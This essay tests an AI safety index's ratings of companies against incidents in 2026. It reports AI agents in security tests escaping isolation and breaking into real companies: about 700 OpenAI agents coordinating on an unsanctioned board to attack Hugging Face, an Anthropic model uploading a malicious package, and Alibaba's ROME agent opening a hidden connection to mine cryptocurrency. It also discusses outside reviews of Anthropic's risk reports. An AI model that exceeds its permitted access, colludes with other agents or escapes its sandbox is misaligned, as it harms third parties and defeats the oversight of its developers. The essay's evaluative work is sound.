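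The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American company, and ordered commanders to remove its products within 180 days. Anthropic sued. Two days after Anthropic published its refusal, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance after a public backlash. The Future of Life Institute says Google did not publicly seek firm guarantees of this kind, and that xAI emphasised what its models could do for soldiers rather than limits on their use.

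Here the companies' conduct roughly follows their order in the index. But this is a single case, and it concerns how a customer uses existing models rather than whether a company should build a more dangerous one. Anthropic's limits also permit a lot. They don't rule out using AI to help choose targets, and Nong pointed out that even a fatal mistake by Anthropic's model in such work would not cross the company's red lines.

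Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment in the same month that it refused the Pentagon's terms. It was willing to lose a large customer to keep one promise, but it would no longer promise to risk its place at the frontier. The dropped commitment is better evidence of whether a careful company would stop.

Some evidence also suggests that the leading companies hold back dangerous models. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks for them. The institute says companies judged systems of this kind too consequential to release without strong restrictions. Anthropic released a version with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public in June, but the US Commerce Department ordered its suspension within days on national security grounds. Similar restrictions later applied to an OpenAI model.

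### Break-ins during security tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents' hacking skills when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a real platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored rather than stealing the answers.

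Anthropic disclosed four break-ins between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company said it had told its models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. British government testers reported a separate case that is not among the four.

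CNN reported Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). Meta and Google both confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems.

These incidents are a useful test of the index because they came to light after 3 June, when the institute stopped collecting evidence for its reviewers. In that edition, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for risk assessment, and Meta got a D+. All four then had the same basic kind of failure. This fits the three equal grades but does not support Meta's lower one.

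None of the index's 37 indicators directly measures how well a company seals off its tests. The closest one covers how a company monitors and controls its models during internal use. Of the nine companies, OpenAI had the clearest public plan for this. One of its most capable models reviews all the actions and reasoning of its internal coding agents and raises an alert if they act against a user's intent or break company rules. OpenAI says the system covers its standard internal coding agents, so it may not have covered agents in a hacking test. Either way, OpenAI had a serious incident despite having the clearest published plan.

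The companies differed more clearly in how they responded to the incidents than in how they failed. The two highest-rated companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, were the most open afterwards. METR's investigation gave the public an outsider's account of what OpenAI's agents had done. Anthropic assessed its own case, which is weaker evidence, but it did not blame everything on the configuration mistake and judged its own models' behaviour misaligned. Meta and Google confirmed their incidents, which gives outsiders less information than a full investigation.

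After OpenAI responded, California sued the company in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

Lower-rated companies have had similar problems. While Alibaba was training an agent called ROME, the agent began probing internal networks, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's firewall, rather than its research team, caught the activity. The company described the incident in a research paper, and the index's reviewers credited Alibaba with dealing with the problem properly. Alibaba has a D- overall, but it was as open about this incident as the leaders.

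### xAI and the sexualised images

After xAI's chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of adults and children, the company first responded publicly on 4 January 2026 by warning users that they would face consequences for making illegal content. On 15 January, it said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Later investigations found that people could still make such images in the separate Grok app and post them on X.

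This fits xAI's failing grade in July 2026, but the panel knew about the scandal when it graded the company, so the two aren't independent. The previous edition is a better test because it came out the month before the scandal. xAI's score of only 0.57 out of 4.3 for current harms was a fair warning, but its overall score wasn't, since it put xAI in fourth place, ahead of Meta and Zhipu (Z.ai).

Higher-rated companies have also responded badly to warnings. The institute cites reports that twelve OpenAI employees flagged a ChatGPT user's conversations as a sign of imminent serious harm and recommended alerting the Canadian police. OpenAI reportedly banned the account but did not contact the police. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised, and the company loosened its criteria for contacting the police.

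The two cases are hard to compare. OpenAI had to judge how dangerous one person was among a vast number of users, while xAI's product was generating illegal images on a huge scale. xAI's case is stronger evidence of carelessness because the company could have tested for this before release and its first fix was incomplete.

### Why raw counts of incidents mislead

Ranking companies by their number of incidents can be arbitrary, because the total depends on what counts as one incident. Among the security break-ins, OpenAI had one attack on Hugging Face, or 700 if each agent counts separately. Anthropic had four incidents, but they may have had a common cause in the way it set up its tests. Google's case could count as one breakout or as three incidents, one for each company entered.

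Even with an agreed way of counting incidents, the number the public hears about depends on how many tests a company runs, how often its models escape, how often the company notices, and how often it tells anyone. The next table uses made-up figures for two companies.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Security tests | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Break-ins per 1,000 tests | 0.5 | 2 |
| Actual break-ins | 5 | 2 |
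| Share noticed and disclosed | 80% | 50% |
| Break-ins the public hears about | 4 | 1 |

Company A's tests are four times as safe as company B's, but A appears to have four times as many incidents. A's record looks worse partly because it tests more and is more honest.

A developer's incident record also depends on how capable its models are. A model has to be good at hacking to break into a real company by accident, so a developer with weaker models could run careless tests for years without an incident. The four companies with confirmed break-ins all have highly capable models. DeepSeek's clean record on break-ins would mean little if it rarely ran such tests, and the institute found no published dangerous-capability tests for its flagship model.

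The number of users has a similar effect on harm to the public. ChatGPT has far more users than Claude, so we would expect more of them to be in crisis or planning violence, even if the two chatbots were equally safe. The institute's grading sheet lists several deaths in connection with ChatGPT and none for Claude, apart from the model's possible role in a military strike. The sheet doesn't adjust these figures for the number of users, so they can't show which chatbot is safer per conversation.

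There are also too few incidents to support a ranking. If two equally careful companies ran the same number of tests and had five break-ins between them, chance alone would produce a split of four to one, or a more uneven one, about 38% of the time. If one company's true rate were double the other's, researchers would need about 70 incidents across the two companies to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

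### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An outside reviewer with access to private records can find problems that never become public incidents. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this kind of speedup. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the work, and AI is plausibly the cause.

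*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version of the report was less reassuring. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also wrote that the overall speed-up plausibly exceeded two. From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

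METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the company had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, and a speed-up of 1.97 is practically the same as two. But the statement should have included the uncertainty, which mattered most because the estimate was right next to a threshold. Outside raters who relied on the public version could not have known about the omission, and they cannot know whether other companies' public reports have similar ones.

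Anthropic gave METR unusually good access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, studied internal data and took no payment. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

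The public can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, since faster competitors could also increase the risk, but readers have to trust METR on much of the reasoning. METR did have the right to say when Anthropic had removed something and whether it affected the conclusions.

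Early in November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended stock market filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". The timing doesn't prove that METR's work caused the change.

METR had also found a problem with an earlier Anthropic report, from February 2026, in which the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published an updated review alongside the original in May and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. In both cases, Anthropic, the highest-rated company, expressed more certainty in its public report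 than its evidence supported.

METR had less access for its October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. Such a veto is still a weakness, because the public would probably never learn about a blocked review.

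ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted METR's findings with calls by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow down. The two are compatible if Anthropic wants all developers to slow down together but won't do so alone. Still, the company's high rating has not led to slower development.

### Which companies let reviewers in

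METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of whether AI agents used inside developers could start operating outside the developers' control. The four highest-rated companies in the index, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all took part, and METR assessed them over the same four weeks. xAI, Zhipu and DeepSeek did not take part.

Agreeing to this kind of review is good evidence of care, because it exposes a company to criticism it could have avoided. The index's division between the top four companies and the rest fits this measure well. The evidence is weaker if the other companies were never asked. It may also be harder for an American evaluator to work inside a Chinese company, for reasons unrelated to how careful the company is.

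Companies that let reviewers in will look worse than they otherwise would. METR's work produced headlines about how fast Anthropic was moving, but the public has no equally detailed estimate for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI, which could be accelerating just as much.

The same is true of problems that a company reports itself. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers it uses to catch dangerous requests (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The company hadn't noticed the gap earlier, and it revised its past assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse. Although the gap counts against Anthropic's safeguards, disclosing it counts in favour of the company's honesty, and a rival that kept quiet about the same gap would have a cleaner record.

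*Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an external review of the August report but had not done so, and recommends that the Trust request one next time.

Anthropic may soon have to get external reviews of some risk reports. Version 3.2 of its policy required a review whenever a report covered models past the threshold for automated research and left out information that a safety researcher would consider important. The reviewers would see everything except what Anthropic had to withhold for legal reasons. If that rule still applies, Anthropic's November announcement should trigger it for any future report with heavy redactions. How the company handles such a report will be a good test of whether it keeps its commitments when they are inconvenient.

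### What a fair test would need

A fair comparison would measure incidents per unit of exposure, such as break-ins per thousand hours of agent testing or serious harms per million conversations. It would also have to account for capability, perhaps by comparing only models that could solve the same set of hacking tasks. Outsiders would need to search each company's logs in the same way, so that a company did not look safer because it had failed to notice a problem. Graders would also have to rate the companies before the incidents, because knowing about a scandal could influence their ratings and create the link between ratings and conduct that researchers were trying to test.

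No published study appears to have done all this. METR's pilot comes closest to an audit on equal terms, because the same group examined four companies over the same period. But it was voluntary, lasted only a month and covered one kind of risk. It also included no low-rated companies, so it couldn't show whether they behave worse.

Other studies cover parts of this question. The new tracker of agent behavior can test models under similar conditions, but it can't observe decisions inside a company. The study of the White House commitments examined whether companies kept their promises, but it relied on public evidence, so a company could get a better result by publishing more.

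Illinois's SB 315 may help show whether higher-rated companies behave more carefully. It requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law, including whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The auditors must follow generally accepted standards, which should make their findings easier to compare. But a company with a vague framework could pass more easily than one with strict rules, so a clean audit would not necessarily mean that the company was careful.

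Companies could provide some of the missing information now. If each one published how many hours its agents spent in security tests, along with every break-in and how it was discovered, outsiders could calculate a rough rate of break-ins per hour. Publishing these details would reveal little about how to build a better model.
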